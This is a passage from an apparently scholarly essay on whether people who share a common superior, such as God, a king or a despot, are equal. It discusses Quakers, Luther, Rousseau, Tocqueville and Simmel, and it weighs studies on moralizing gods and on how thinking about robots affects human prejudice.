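The early Quakers, a religious movement that began in England around 1650, concluded from their subjection to God that they should show the same manners to people of every rank. Their founder, George Fox, wrote in his *Journal* that God had forbidden him to take off his hat to anyone, high or low, and had required him to say "thee" and "thou" to everybody, though polite people said "you" to their social superiors. At Launceston in 1656, a judge ordered Fox to take off his hat and asked him where the Bible mentioned hats. Fox cited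 the three men in the Book of Daniel who went into a fiery furnace wearing theirs. The judge fined him and sent him back to prison.

Robert Barclay, who wrote the Quakers' main work of theology in the 1670s, explained why Quaker men refused to take off their hats to other people. They took off their hats when they prayed, so the gesture was a sign of worship and they could not offer it to a human being. This reasoning applies the sole master argument to respect. A Quaker could be friendly to a duke, but he would not show him a kind of respect that belonged to God.

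The Quakers did not extend the argument to authority. Barclay insisted that they had no wish to abolish the relations between prince and people or between master and servant. A Quaker servant might keep his hat on and call his master "thou", but he remained a servant. Some Quakers owned slaves for more than a century after Fox began preaching, although other Quakers protested, and the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not ban slaveholding among its members until 1776. Still, judges and fathers flew into rages when Quakers refused to take off their hats, and judges sent people to prison for it, which suggests that taking off one's hat did much to keep ranks in place.

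The German peasants who rebelled in 1525 asked for more. In the third of their Twelve Articles, they objected that lords held them as property, although Christ had redeemed everyone with his blood, the shepherd as well as the highest lord. They concluded that they were free. To redeem something is to buy it back, so the peasants made the same claim about Christ that Rashi made about the exodus. Their claim had support in St Paul, who told the Christians of Corinth that they were "bought with a price" and should not become the servants of men. The peasants added that they still wanted rulers and would gladly obey proper authorities in everything Christian.

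Martin Luther, the theologian whose protests had started the Reformation, replied in *Admonition to Peace*. He blamed the lords for the unrest, but he rejected the third article completely. He said that Abraham and the other patriarchs had slaves and that St Paul told slaves to obey. He argued that a slave can be a Christian and have Christian freedom, just as a prisoner or a sick man can be a Christian. Luther also called the article robbery, because a serf who went free would be taking his own body from the lord who owned it. He concluded that the peasants wanted to turn Christ's spiritual kingdom into a worldly one, and that no worldly kingdom can survive unless some people are lords and others subjects.

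Luther's comparison with the prisoner is sound. A prisoner can be his jailer's equal before God and still be in jail, so equality before God does not by itself set anyone free. The charge of robbery is much weaker, because it assumes that the lord owns the serf, which the peasants denied. Luther's last claim does not answer them either. They had offered to obey rulers, and a kingdom can have rulers without serfs. The lords' armies put down the revolt within months and killed tens of thousands of people.

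In an 1843 manuscript on Hegel's theory of the state, Karl Marx wrote that just as Christians are equal in heaven and unequal on earth, the citizens of a modern state are equal in the heaven of politics and unequal in the rest of their lives. A banker and his porter have the same rights as citizens, but the porter still works for the banker. Marx was mainly criticizing the state, and he took the point about Christians to be obvious.

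The remark is a fair description of Luther's view, but it fits the Talmud less well, since a labourer who may leave at noon with his wages has gained something on earth. Rav used the argument to take a particular power away from employers, while Luther refused to let it take any power away from lords. The serfs' equality therefore had no effect on anyone they had to deal with.

### Equality without God

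If people are equal because of God, someone who stops believing in God may wonder whether they are equal at all. Friedrich Nietzsche thought they were not. In the Standard Ebooks text of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Zarathustra tells a group of "higher men" that the common people deny that higher men exist, because everyone is equal before God. He replies that God has died, and adds, "Before the populace, however, we will not be equal." He calls God the higher men's greatest danger and says that only now can they become masters.

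Nietzsche may be right that many Europeans believed in equality because they believed in God. But equality does not have to be false if God does not exist, since there might be another reason for it. Without God, would-be masters also lose some of their justifications. Kings can no longer claim, as Filmer did for them, that God appointed them, and slave-owners can no longer use Augustine's argument that God has punished their slaves. Someone who is cleverer or braver than his neighbours has to explain why this entitles him to rule them.

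The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a more careful version of the worry in *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002). He asks what, in Locke's view, makes all human beings equal when they differ so much in intelligence. His answer is a range property, the kind of basis for equality that secular philosophers also look for. Almost everyone can reason well enough to work out that there is a God and that they have duties to him. A professor may reason far better than a ploughman, but they are equals because both can reason at least this well.

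Locke's theory must explain why the threshold matters so much and the differences above it so little. Waldron thinks that Locke's answer depends on God. On this reading, God has sent everyone who can recognise their maker into the world with a task, and other people have no right to interfere with it. A professor's ability to give a more elegant proof makes no difference to God. Waldron argues that without God, the theory has no reason to draw the line at that point or to ignore the differences above it. *One Another's Equals* (2017) is more cautious. It sets out religious grounds for equality at length, but does not claim that equality cannot be defended without them.

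A critic might raise an old dilemma against Waldron: if God has no reason for valuing people equally, his doing so is arbitrary, and if he has one, we can give the same reason ourselves and leave God out. Waldron's Locke can reply that God values people equally because they can know and serve their maker, an ability that is important only if they have a maker.

Secular philosophers therefore need a different reason for ignoring the differences above the threshold. Ian Carter offers one in "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011). He argues that once we know someone is capable of running her own life, we owe it to her as an agent not to measure how capable she is. For example, an official at a polling station checks that a voter is old enough to vote, but he does not test how well she understands the tax system and count her vote for less if she does badly. Doing so would be insulting even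 if the test were accurate.

Carter's argument does not mention a superior, so if it succeeds, human equality does not need one. It works best for dealings between officials and citizens. Teachers and employers measure people's abilities all the time, usually without insulting them, and Carter has to explain why they may do this when officials may not. He also has to decide what to say about people who never reach the threshold, such as those with the most severe mental disabilities. Locke, as Waldron reads him, has the same problem, because a newborn baby cannot work out that God exists. Many believers would answer that God loves the baby anyway, but then the baby is our equal because God loves her, and her subjection to him has very little to do with it.

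## Why did Montesquieu, Rousseau and Tocqueville distrust equality under a master?

Montesquieu, Rousseau and Tocqueville accepted that people can be equal because they all have the same master. But they thought this equality was worth little, whereas Hobbes and many religious writers thought it was worth having. Tocqueville also thought it could make people easier to rule.

### Everything and nothing

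In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French judge and political writer Montesquieu distinguishes three kinds of government. In a republic, the people or some part of them hold supreme power; in a monarchy, one person rules by fixed laws; and in a despotism, one person directs everything by his own will and whim. Montesquieu writes that people are equal in a republic "because they are everything" and equal under a despot "because they are nothing" (translation from the quotations site WIST, 2026).

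The remark comes at the end of a chapter about courts. Montesquieu says that legal formalities multiply wherever a state values its subjects' honour, property and lives, because such a state will not take these away without a long inquiry. He contrasts this with Turkey, where he believed that a pasha heard a dispute briefly, had the parties beaten on the soles of their feet as he pleased, and sent them home. (Montesquieu relied on travellers' tales, and Ottoman judges followed much more procedure than this.) A merchant and his porter would be equals before such a pasha because he would listen properly to neither, whereas Hobbes's judge has to hear both sides.

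A master can therefore treat everyone equally and still treat them all badly. If one landlord mends all his tenants' roofs and another mends none, both treat their tenants equally, but the second landlord's tenants all live under leaking roofs. Ronald Dworkin later made a related point with the example of a dictatorship.

However, "everything" and "nothing" describe how much power people have in the state, not how much they have over one another. Citizens of a republic are everything because they rule, and Montesquieu holds that love of country, which he equates with love of equality, keeps a republic going. A despot's subjects are nothing compared with him, but they may still have considerable power over one another. A man whose neighbour cannot give him orders is better off in that respect than the neighbour's slave, even if the despot could have all three killed tomorrow.

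### If the despot could be God

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a philosopher from Geneva, wrote his *Discourse on Inequality* for the Academy of Dijon's 1754 competition. Its second part begins with the first man who fenced off a piece of ground, said it was his, and found people simple enough to believe him. In Rousseau's account, inequality then grows in three stages. Property and law divide the rich from the poor, the appointment of magistrates divides the powerful from the weak, and when the magistrates' power becomes arbitrary, there are only masters and slaves. The despot's subjects are then equal again, as people were before anyone owned anything, but this time because none of them counts for anything.

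The two equalities are very different to live under. Rousseau's earliest people do not depend on one another, so a man driven from one tree can go to the next, while a despot's subjects have nowhere else to go. Their only law is their master's will, and only his own passions restrain him. Rousseau concludes that they owe him nothing, and that deposing or strangling a sultan is as lawful as his disposing of their lives the day before. Rousseau's despot is at war with everyone he rules, whereas Hobbes wanted an absolute sovereign so that people could live in peace.

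Rousseau also explains why people let themselves fall into this position. He argues that ambitious men pay more attention to the people below them than to those above, and accept a master so that they can become masters themselves. A courtier may tolerate the king's insults because he hopes to govern a province. If Rousseau is right, many subjects support a despot because they expect to rank above their neighbours.

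Rousseau returned to the subject in July 1767, after the Marquis de Mirabeau, a French economist, sent him a book by Le Mercier de la Rivière in favour of "legal despotism". Le Mercier believed that the natural laws of society are so evident that an all-powerful ruler would see them and enforce them in his own interest. Rousseau made two objections in *Lettre a Monsieur le Marquis de Mirabeau*. First, governing consists of applying rules and making exceptions according to the time and place, so the right course is hardly ever evident. Second, even when people know what is in their interest, they seldom do it. A spendthrift knows he is ruining himself and carries on. Despots are as ambitious, jealous, amorous and weak as the rest of us, so Rousseau thought the system would suit the people of Utopia but be useless for real people. The second objection also applies to Hobbes, who hoped that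 a king would treat his subjects fairly because his wealth and power come from theirs.

Rousseau then described what he called the great problem of politics, finding a form of government that puts the law above men. He compared it to squaring the circle and admitted that he thought it insoluble. In that case, he wrote, we should go to the other extreme and put one man as far above the law as possible, adding, "I would like the despot to be able to be God." He saw nothing bearable between the strictest democracy and the most perfect Hobbism, because constant conflict between men and laws over which is supreme puts a state in permanent civil war.

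Rousseau does not explain why a divine despot would solve his problem, but the rest of the letter makes the reason fairly clear. We want laws to be supreme because they keep private passions out of public decisions. For example, a law fixing the rate of tax stops a collector from charging his enemy double. But human beings have to interpret and enforce the law, which lets their passions back in. God would have no such passions. He would know the facts of every case, including those that call for an exception, and he would want nothing that his subjects own, so nobody could bribe him. He would never leave the throne to a worse successor. His will would do everything Rousseau wanted the law to do, so there would be no danger in putting him above it.

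A human despot fails on all these counts. In the next line of the letter, Rousseau thinks of Caligula, Nero and Tiberius, and says he rolls on the ground and groans at being a man. He adds a second problem, finding a rule of succession that would keep such men off the throne, and calls it a mad idea that he hopes never to take up again.

Rousseau wrote the letter in despair, not as a plan, and a divine despot would not have satisfied him completely. In *The Social Contract*, published five years earlier, he held that to give up one's freedom is to give up being human. People under a perfect despot would be safe from abuse but would have no part in making their laws.

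### Equal to all but one

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought that most people would accept such a bargain even with an imperfect master. In *Democracy in America*, he begins from an ideal state in which everyone has an equal share in governing, so nobody can tyrannize anyone else and all are completely equal and completely free. Short of this ideal, he thinks, people can have a great deal of equality and no freedom. He imagines someone who is the equal of everybody else in the country "save one, who is the master of all without distinction". This master picks his agents from all of them alike.

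These agents complicate the villagers' equality. Suppose the master of a village of a hundred households chooses five of them by lot to collect taxes. Before the draw, every household has the same chance of being chosen. Afterwards, five have authority over the other ninety-five. Tocqueville's villagers therefore have an equal chance of authority, but not equal authority. They still differ from villagers under an aristocracy, where the office of tax collector passes from father to son.

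Tocqueville calls absolute kings the most efficient levellers of ranks among their subjects, and he thinks both the kings and their subjects have reasons to want the levelling. He observes that people who are used to equality cannot bear to obey a neighbour. They don't envy the sovereign, because he is so plainly above them all, and when they give him a new power, they each feel they are taking it from their equals. A ruler who wants to concentrate power need only love equality, or persuade people that he does.

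The ruler's own reason for levelling his subjects is that nobles limit his power. Tocqueville points out that they used to carry out much of the work of government by right of birth, so the king could not dismiss them when he liked, and his power never fell with its full weight on ordinary people. In his 1896 essay *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel says that high rank among subjects competes with the autocrat's supremacy, both in fact and in people's minds, which gives the autocrat an interest in levelling it. *The social Theory of Georg Simmel* reports that he also thought equality could help produce a ruler, because where everyone is perfectly equal, a slight advantage is enough to put one person above all the rest.

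Simmel writes that people who are all subordinate to one person are equal "in so far", meaning only in that respect, and that only part of each person's life goes into the relationship. A prince may rule his people as taxpayers and soldiers without caring what they paint, read or believe. Simmel thinks modern individuality began under the despots of Renaissance Italy, who let people do much as they liked outside politics because this made their rule easier to tolerate. Two Florentines could be equally powerless in the city's government but differ widely in talents, friends and fortune.

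In the second part of the essay, Simmel also claims that the higher a superior stands, the more equal the people below will be. His example is the Christian God, who is so far above believers that the differences between them vanish. This turns the comparison argument into a claim about how groups behave. But Simmel says that a high superior either presupposes equality or produces it, which are different claims. People who already regard one another as equals may be more inclined to believe in a God equally distant from them all.

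### Neighbours who do not need one another

Tocqueville also claims that equality under a central power leaves people isolated and dependent. In an aristocracy, he says, everyone is tied to somebody above him whose protection he needs and somebody below him whose help he can demand. When ranks disappear, these ties disappear too. Citizens are then independent, since they owe nothing to anyone and expect nothing from anyone, but they are also weak. A man in trouble turns to the state because his neighbours are as weak as he is and busy with their own affairs. In his view this suits a despot, who can forgive his subjects for not loving him as long as they do not love one another.

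The ruler Tocqueville feared most would look after people's safety, supply their needs, direct their work and divide up their inheritances. It would not be cruel, and he found that neither "despot" nor "tyrant" described it. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adult life, it would keep people in "perpetual childhood". It would seldom force anyone to act, but its many small, uniform rules would stop people from doing things for themselves, until they lost the habit of trying.

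Montesquieu's pasha abuses people, whereas Tocqueville's guardian takes care of them. The divine despot Rousseau wished for would remove the fear of abuse, but Tocqueville's objection would still apply. If a perfect ruler managed everyone's affairs, people would get just as little practice in managing them, and perhaps less, since they could always count on the ruler to do it better.

Tocqueville thought ignorance made the danger worse. When all the subjects are equal and uneducated, the government can hire whoever has knowledge and become far more capable than any single subject. His example is the pasha of Egypt in his own day, who found a very ignorant and very equal population, brought in European science to govern it, and "made the country his manufactory, and the inhabitants his workmen".

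Tocqueville did not think equality had to lead to rule by a master. The Americans he met were equal but not isolated, and he credited this to local self-government. It is hard to interest a man in the fate of the nation, but he will go to a meeting about a proposed road across the end of his estate, and there he will find that he needs his neighbours' votes. Tocqueville also recommended private associations, a free press and independent courts, through which weak people can get help from someone other than the ruler.

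If Tocqueville is right about the Americans, equals drift apart mainly because they have nothing to decide together, and people under an absolute master, by definition, decide nothing together. But one visitor's comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and his account of America is badly flawed. He writes that the inhabitants of the United States had never known "the mutual relation of master and inferior". When he published this in 1840, about two and a half million of them were slaves, a fact he had discussed at length in his first volume.

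### What becomes of the agents

A human master cannot collect every tax and judge every quarrel himself. Morellet's *On relying on the power of evidence*, from the same year as Rousseau's letter, describes how a sovereign gives part of his power to a general, who gives part of it to the officers under him, and so on down to the lowest. Each man must obey the one directly above him and may not ask whether the order is just. A sergeant in such a system is a subject who also rules those below him as a small despot, and a peasant who refuses to obey him is refusing to obey the king.

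Simmel therefore says that a group under one ruler may form a pyramid instead of a level mass. Sometimes power trickles down from a ruler too lazy or ignorant to keep it, and the people nearest to him hold most of what he loses. At other times the pyramid grows from the bottom, as when a few members of a trade get rich and the others come to depend on them.

Medieval feudalism grew in two ways. Kings short of money paid their officials in land, at first only for life or for as long as the king wished, but the officials' families gradually turned it into property. Meanwhile, small farmers gave their land to powerful lords and received it back on condition of service. In Germany this left the crown with little but its title, while the French kings used the same system to organize and control their realm.

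The history of the fiefs shows a weakness in the derived rank argument, which assumes that the superior can always take back the rank he granted. A king who has given a duke an army and a province may be unable to take them back.

Milovan Djilas described a modern case in *The New Class* (1957). He argues that Communist parties got rid of landowners and capitalists in the name of a classless society, and that their own officials then became a ruling class. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Milovan Djilas*, he was a key figure in Yugoslavia's wartime Partisan movement and post-war government before he became one of the system's best-known critics. The Yugoslav government had already imprisoned him when the book appeared.

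He bases this on Roman law's definition of property as the use, enjoyment and disposal of goods. Party officials did all three with nationalized goods, so in his view they owned them, regardless of the law. He cites another author's figures for the Soviet Union in 1935, when an average worker earned 1,800 rubles a year and the secretary of a district party committee received 45,000 in pay and allowances, 25 times as much. Officials also got houses, cars and places in special rest homes according to their rank.

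Almost anyone could join this class. Djilas says that its most steadfast members were former workers, that nobody inherited a place in it, and that entry required complete loyalty to the party. This arrangement came close to Tocqueville's picture of a master who picks his agents from everyone alike, yet it was still steeply ranked. Open entry helped those who joined, but it did not make everyone else their equal. Djilas adds that the officials did not think of themselves as a class, because they belonged to a movement that was supposed to abolish classes. If they believed they had already achieved equality, they were unlikely to notice complaints about inequality.

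Being an insider gave Djilas both knowledge and a grievance, and his pay figures are second-hand and cover one year. His case also changes over time. Stalin was a common superior in the full sense, since Djilas says he saw people only as obedient subjects or as enemies. After Stalin died, some of his agents took his place as the superior and ruled as a group. Djilas thinks the officials had by then grown strong enough to want protection from their own leader.

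### The distant king

A defender of equality under a master could point out that Montesquieu was a baron and that Tocqueville came from an old noble family. Tocqueville praises the wealthy and influential men of aristocratic countries, whom a government could not easily oppress. The peasants on their estates had more to fear from these men than from the government.

Simmel describes how a king could help such peasants. He quotes the historian William Stubbs on England under William the Conqueror, where everyone remained the king's man first. The king could tax people and summon them to his courts without going through their lords, and they could look to him for protection. Simmel thinks the top and bottom of a hierarchy are natural allies, because both are often in conflict with the middle. The alliance fails when the middle rank separates them. Where nobles acted as the king's judges and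 tax collectors, they could block the laws he made for the peasants' benefit, since he had nobody else to carry them out.

The Habsburg emperor Joseph II, an absolute monarch, illustrates both possibilities. In 1781 he decreed that peasants in Bohemia could marry, move away or learn a trade without their lord's permission. They still had no say in the government, so in Montesquieu's sense they remained nothing. But a ploughman could now marry a woman from another estate even if his lord objected. In 1789 Joseph tried to replace the peasants' unpaid labour with money payments. The nobles resisted, and his successor withdrew the reform the following year.

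The ploughman's gain is a good answer to the charge that equality under a master is worthless. He is still powerless against the emperor, but his lord, whom he has to deal with every week, has less power over him. Tocqueville partly concedes the point when he says that people at the start of a democratic revolution strengthen the central government to take local affairs out of the aristocrats' hands.

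The answer depends on the new master staying distant. An emperor in Vienna does not know which ploughman wants to marry whom. Tocqueville says that the tyranny of the Roman emperors was terrible for a few people but never reached most of their subjects, because no emperor could manage the details of daily life across so large an empire. The guardian he feared would manage those details. A peasant who exchanged his lord for such a ruler would no longer have to obey a neighbour, but the ruler would watch him at least as closely as his lord did.

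The equality gained under a master may also outlast him, as it outlasted the kings who had created it in France. Tocqueville thinks people lose political freedom as soon as they neglect it, but that equality is hard to destroy once it has become part of their laws, habits and manners.

Equality under a master proved more fragile in Bohemia. Simmel reports that after the peasants got rid of the last remnants of serfdom in 1848, the poorer ones demanded a division of the common land. The richer peasants opposed them, just as the lords had opposed all the peasants. The two groups had long been unequal, but the differences had not been visible while both were subject to the lords.

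## Do people with a common superior treat one another more equally?

Joseph II's peasants had a common superior, but so much else was changing in Bohemia that we cannot tell from their history what the common superior contributed. A direct test would put a hundred villages under one ruler, leave a hundred similar ones without a ruler, and compare how the villagers treat one another. Nobody has run that experiment, but psychologists and anthropologists have studied people who believe in a god and people who have just been thinking about robots.

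### Coins for a distant stranger

*Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (Purzycki and colleagues, 2016) tested, with 591 people at eight sites, whether people are fairer to strangers of their own religion if they believe in a god who knows what they do and punishes them. *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) extended the research to 2,228 people, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Turkana herders in Kenya and Hindus in Mauritius. These include the original 591, so the second study is only partly an independent check.

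Both teams used a game that lets people cheat without getting caught:

1. A player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die that has two colours. One cup is for the player, and the other is for an unnamed believer in the same god who lives in a distant village.
2. The player silently chooses a cup and rolls the die.
3. If one colour comes up, the coin goes into the chosen cup. If the other colour comes up, it goes into the other cup.
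4. The player repeats this for all 30 coins, and the researchers pay out whatever is in each cup.

Nobody else knows which cup the player chose, so after any roll he can pretend he chose the other one. An honest player puts 15 coins in each cup on average, and between 10 and 20 about 96 per cent of the time. A man who keeps 18 coins may have been lucky, but if a hundred players keep 18 on average, some of them cheated. Another round replaces the player's own cup with one for a believer in his village, to test whether he favours his neighbours over strangers.

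Lang and colleagues also asked each player four yes-or-no questions about whether his god can and does watch and punish people, and averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The odds that a coin went to the distant stranger were 26 per cent higher for players who scored 1 than for those who scored 0 when the other cup was the player's own, and 22 per cent higher when it was a neighbour's. For example, if a player who scored 0 gave the stranger 13 coins, a similar player who scored 1 would give nearly 15. The difference is modest and the estimates are imprecise. The 26 per cent could plausibly be as low as 6 or as high as 49.

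The team found a similar pattern in the Dictator Game, in which players have no die and divide ten coins however they like. Players with the top score gave the stranger up to 1.25 coins more at their own expense, and up to 0.89 more at a neighbour's expense.

Only some features of the god made a difference. Players were no fairer to distant believers if they thought their god was good at rewarding people, or if they thought that a local spirit, such as the garden spirit Tupunus on the island of Tanna, watches and punishes. *Gods are watching and so what?*, which also covers 15 sites, found no reliable sign that people cooperated more if they listed moral wrongs among the things that anger their god. People who thought their god knew more, or punished more readily, generally did cooperate more.

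These results fit the impartial judge argument better than the others, because people in the games were fairer when they thought the god was watching. On the comparison argument, a god who never looked at human beings would still make their differences negligible, and on the sole master argument, a god could own everyone without checking what they did with their coins. A lord in Hobbes's commonwealth can bully a farmer on the road and hope that the farmer never gets to court, but if he believes in an all-seeing god, he can't expect to escape that god's judgment.

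The evidence that belief causes fairness is weaker. At some sites, Lang and colleagues reminded randomly chosen players of their god, for instance by having them play inside a temple or at a table covered with religious pictures. These players were no fairer to distant believers than players who got no reminder. The researchers point out that most players without a reminder already split the coins almost evenly, and that the labels on the cups mentioned religion and may have reminded everybody. Both explanations are reasonable, but it is also possible that communities that teach children to be fair happen to teach them about a punishing god.

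The data had other problems. Two research assistants at one site made up results, and the team threw out the data from 72 participants. At some sites the most common answer was the highest possible one, which left few people who believed in a less watchful god for comparison.

The games also do not test whether believers of high and low rank treat each other as equals. The recipient is anonymous, so a player cannot give more to a chief than to a beggar. A landowner could divide his coins honestly with a stranger and still expect his tenants to stand when he walks in. The studies do show that some believers favour themselves and their neighbours less, which is a kind of equal treatment.

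### People under another god

If people are fairer to one another because they share a superior, they should be less fair to someone who has a different one. Lang and colleagues tested this by replacing the distant believer with a person of another religion. They chose groups that were not in direct conflict with the players' own.

In the game with the die, belief in a watching and punishing god did not reliably stop players from cheating outsiders. In the Dictator Game, players with the top score gave outsiders up to 1.23 coins more, but this result was clear only after the researchers adjusted for how close and similar players felt to the outsiders. When players had to choose between an outsider and a distant believer in their own god, the score had no clear effect overall. A higher score tended to go with more coins for the outsider at the Christian sites and fewer at the other sites.

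The law in Leviticus similarly distinguishes Israelites from their foreign slaves. A Christian who thinks God made everyone has more reason to count the outsider as a fellow subject. This would explain the difference between the sites, but Lang and colleagues warn that they would need larger samples and more religions with a universal message to be sure.

There is weak evidence in the other direction. When their own money was at stake, players who were reminded of the god gave outsiders slightly more in both games than players who were not. In the Dictator Game the difference was about a third of a coin, which could be chance.

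### Through God's eyes

How people treat outsiders matters most when the two sides are fighting. In *Thinking from God's perspective decreases biased valuation* (2016), Ginges and colleagues questioned 555 young Muslim Palestinians, aged 12 to 18 according to Why Evolution Is True's *Does seeing things from God's point of view make you less biased?* (2016). The participants read stories in which somebody could kill a man to save five children. The children were Palestinian in one version and Jewish Israeli in another. Participants said whether they thought the man should die and what they thought Allah's view would be.

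Many of them were more willing to save the Palestinian children than the Jewish ones. Fewer showed this preference when they answered from Allah's point of view. According to press reports, the bias fell by almost 30 per cent, so most of it remained.

Other groups have given similar answers. Pasek et al. (2020) gave related dilemmas to 384 Jewish Israelis and to 539 Christians and Hindus in Fiji, asking whether a man should sacrifice his life to save five people of his own religion or of another. Participants thought God would approve of saving the outsiders more than they themselves did. SPSP's *Religious believers think God values the lives of out-group members more* adds that people who preferred to save their own group thought God would be less likely to share that preference.

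Smith, Pasek and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking about God discourages dehumanization of religious outgroups*, ran seven studies with 2,323 people, nearly all of them American Christians. In most of the studies, participants rated how human other groups are, both in their own view and in the view they thought God would hold or want them to hold. Thinking about God made them less inclined to treat outsiders as less than human.

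All this supports the most modest conclusion to draw from having a common superior, that the subjects are equal in the superior's eyes. It also shows that little may follow from that equality. The young Palestinians thought that Allah valued the children more equally than they did, but they still preferred their own side when they answered for themselves.

The method also has a weakness. The same people answered the question twice, and someone asked for his own view and then for God's may assume that the two should differ. He may also attribute to God the answer he thinks a good person would give.

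*Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009) reports that people's opinions on social and ethical questions match what they think God believes more closely than what they think other people believe. Changing people's own opinions also changed their estimates of God's. Believers do not simply copy their views onto God, since Ginges and his colleagues found a gap between the two. But if a war makes someone hate his neighbours more, he may soon come to think that God hates them too.

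Participants risk nothing by killing a man in a story, but real dealings between enemies require trust. *In their God we trust* (2025) warns that people may believe God wants them to value outsiders and still not cooperate with them, for example because they suspect that the outsiders' religion encourages hostility. *Palestinians and Israelis believe the others* gives some reason for hope. Muslim Palestinians and Jewish Israelis both thought that belief in God encourages the other side to be generous towards outsiders, which the researchers had not expected.

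Religion also involves more than beliefs about God. Argo, who worked on the Palestinian study, told Carnegie Mellon University that other research in conflict zones has linked collective rituals and frequent attendance at a place of worship to support for violence. Believers can therefore hear at worship that God values everyone and still support violence.

### Gods who support rank

In many societies, chiefs and priests have used the gods to put themselves above their neighbours. In a 2016 paper in *Nature*, Joseph Watts and colleagues studied an extreme case, human sacrifice, in 93 traditional Austronesian cultures, a family found from Madagascar to Easter Island. The victims were typically of low status, such as slaves, and priests or chiefs typically ordered the killings.

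Watts and colleagues sorted the cultures by how far children inherited their parents' wealth and standing. They found human sacrifice in 5 of the 20 egalitarian cultures, 17 of the 46 moderately stratified ones and 18 of the 27 most stratified ones. These counts do not show whether sacrifice or stratification came first, since a chief who is already powerful may find it easier to have people killed.

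To investigate whether sacrifice or social strata came first, the researchers used a family tree of the Austronesian languages, which shows roughly how the cultures split from one another. They compared statistical models in which sacrifice and social strata arise and disappear independently along the branches with models in which each affects the chance that the other will change. The models in which the two affect each other fitted better. In these models, human sacrifice helped to keep social strata in place once they had appeared, and made a shift to strictly inherited classes more likely.

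These histories are reconstructions, since nobody recorded most of the changes. The descriptions of the cultures come from ethnographers and other visitors, who may have exaggerated some practices and missed others. The study also concerns one violent ritual, not belief in gods in general. But it fits a broader pattern. *Gods are watching and so what?* notes that belief in punishing gods tends to go with political stratification, though it warns of biases in the ethnographic databases behind this finding.

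A punishing god may therefore make a believer fairer to distant strangers while helping a chief to rule the believer's own community. The sacrificial victim and the chief were subject to the same gods in different ways, because the chief, unlike the victim, could say what the gods wanted. The levelling claim fails at its second step wherever people accept an intermediary like the chief.

### Robots as outsiders and rivals

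Robots might draw human beings together without being their god or king. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) suggested in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* that people who think about robots see other human beings as more like themselves. A Christian and a Muslim disagree about a great deal, but unlike a robot, both eat and sleep.

They tested this in six studies of 181 to 729 people each, most or all of them recruited online. The first found only that people who were more anxious about robots tended to be less anxious about immigrants and people of other races, religions or sexual orientations. In the second, some participants read an article about robots taking over human jobs, and others read that robots were a passing fad. Those who read about the takeover named an average of 0.38 groups, out of four, that they would not want as neighbours, compared with 0.59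 for the others.

The third study comes closest to the idea of a machine as a superior. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation, in roles such as their company's manager, a politician or their country's military commander. Half also rated an advanced humanoid robot for the same roles. This half rated the human groups about 8 points higher than the other half did.

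That result may only reflect a change in how people use the rating scale. Someone who has just given a robot commander 10 points may give an immigrant 70 instead of 62 without liking immigrants any better. The comparison argument has much the same problem, as in the example of the chess players and the grandmaster.

The fourth study tried to measure behaviour. Participants played the treasurer of an imaginary community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members shown in photographs. When all the members were human, participants gave Black members $4.67 less than white members on average. When the community also had robots, the gap was $1.29, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap for Asian members fell from $2.58 to $1.18, but this change could easily have been due to chance.

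In the fifth study, writing about the growing robot workforce led people to put themselves in the same category as more human groups, but it had no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues suspected that their new measure of identity had distracted participants. The effect on prejudice returned in the sixth study, but its instructions asked people to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to suggesting the answer. Across all the studies, the effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

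Other researchers have found the opposite. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 people. In seven of the studies, which used survey data from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017, people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes an experiment from the same research in which participants who had to lay off workers dismissed more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was restructuring.

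*Let Man Have Dominion*, a large survey experiment, likewise found that people who felt automation threatened their status wanted tighter limits on both immigration and technology. But when Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, told participants in three studies that automation threatened jobs more than immigration or trade did, their views on immigration and trade did not change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

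Jackson and colleagues also found contrary evidence in data from 37 countries. Over 42 years, prejudice increased more in the countries that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose there. They suggest that people feel closer to one another when they think of robots as a separate group, but compete with one another when they think of automation as an economic change. This is plausible, since a worker who loses his job to a machine has to think about paying rent as well as about what he shares with other people. Their experiments did not test it, however, and few of the online participants lost anything by taking part.

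Newer experiments measured people's attitude to rank itself. In *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, Dolan (2026) describes three studies by Liying Xu, Feng Yu and colleagues with 270, 400 and 458 Chinese participants. In the first, people who read that robots might replace human workers felt less in control of their lives than people who read that robots were a fad. Those who felt less in control had a stronger preference for clear hierarchies. In the second, the threat did not have this effect if participants first wrote about a time when they had been in control.

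In the third study, participants watched a video of robots either performing tasks well or struggling with them, and then read an essay about society. Watching capable robots made participants favor hierarchy more if they had read that society was disorderly and unprepared, but not if they had read that it had strong laws for dealing with artificial intelligence. Yu cautions that all the participants came from China, where he thinks people accept unequal hierarchies more readily, and that they may have confused robots with AI in general.

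Xu and colleagues used much the same pair of articles as Jackson and colleagues. The two results can both be true, because less prejudice between groups does not guarantee more equality of rank within a workplace. After reading about robots, a man might become happier to work beside an immigrant and also want it to be clearer which of them is in charge.

In all these studies the machines were outsiders or rivals, and nobody had to obey them. The robots in the imaginary community lived alongside the humans with roughly equal status, and the robot commander was a candidate whom participants could reject. People who unite against a rival may behave differently once it has won and some of them can get ahead by working for it.

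### Equality without a superior

The American anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people can keep one another equal without any superior. In a 1993 article and later in his book *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he collected descriptions of small societies, many of them nomadic bands of foragers, that had no strong leaders. In his account, some members of these societies always want to dominate the rest, and the rest join together to prevent it. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate anyone who tries to lead them.

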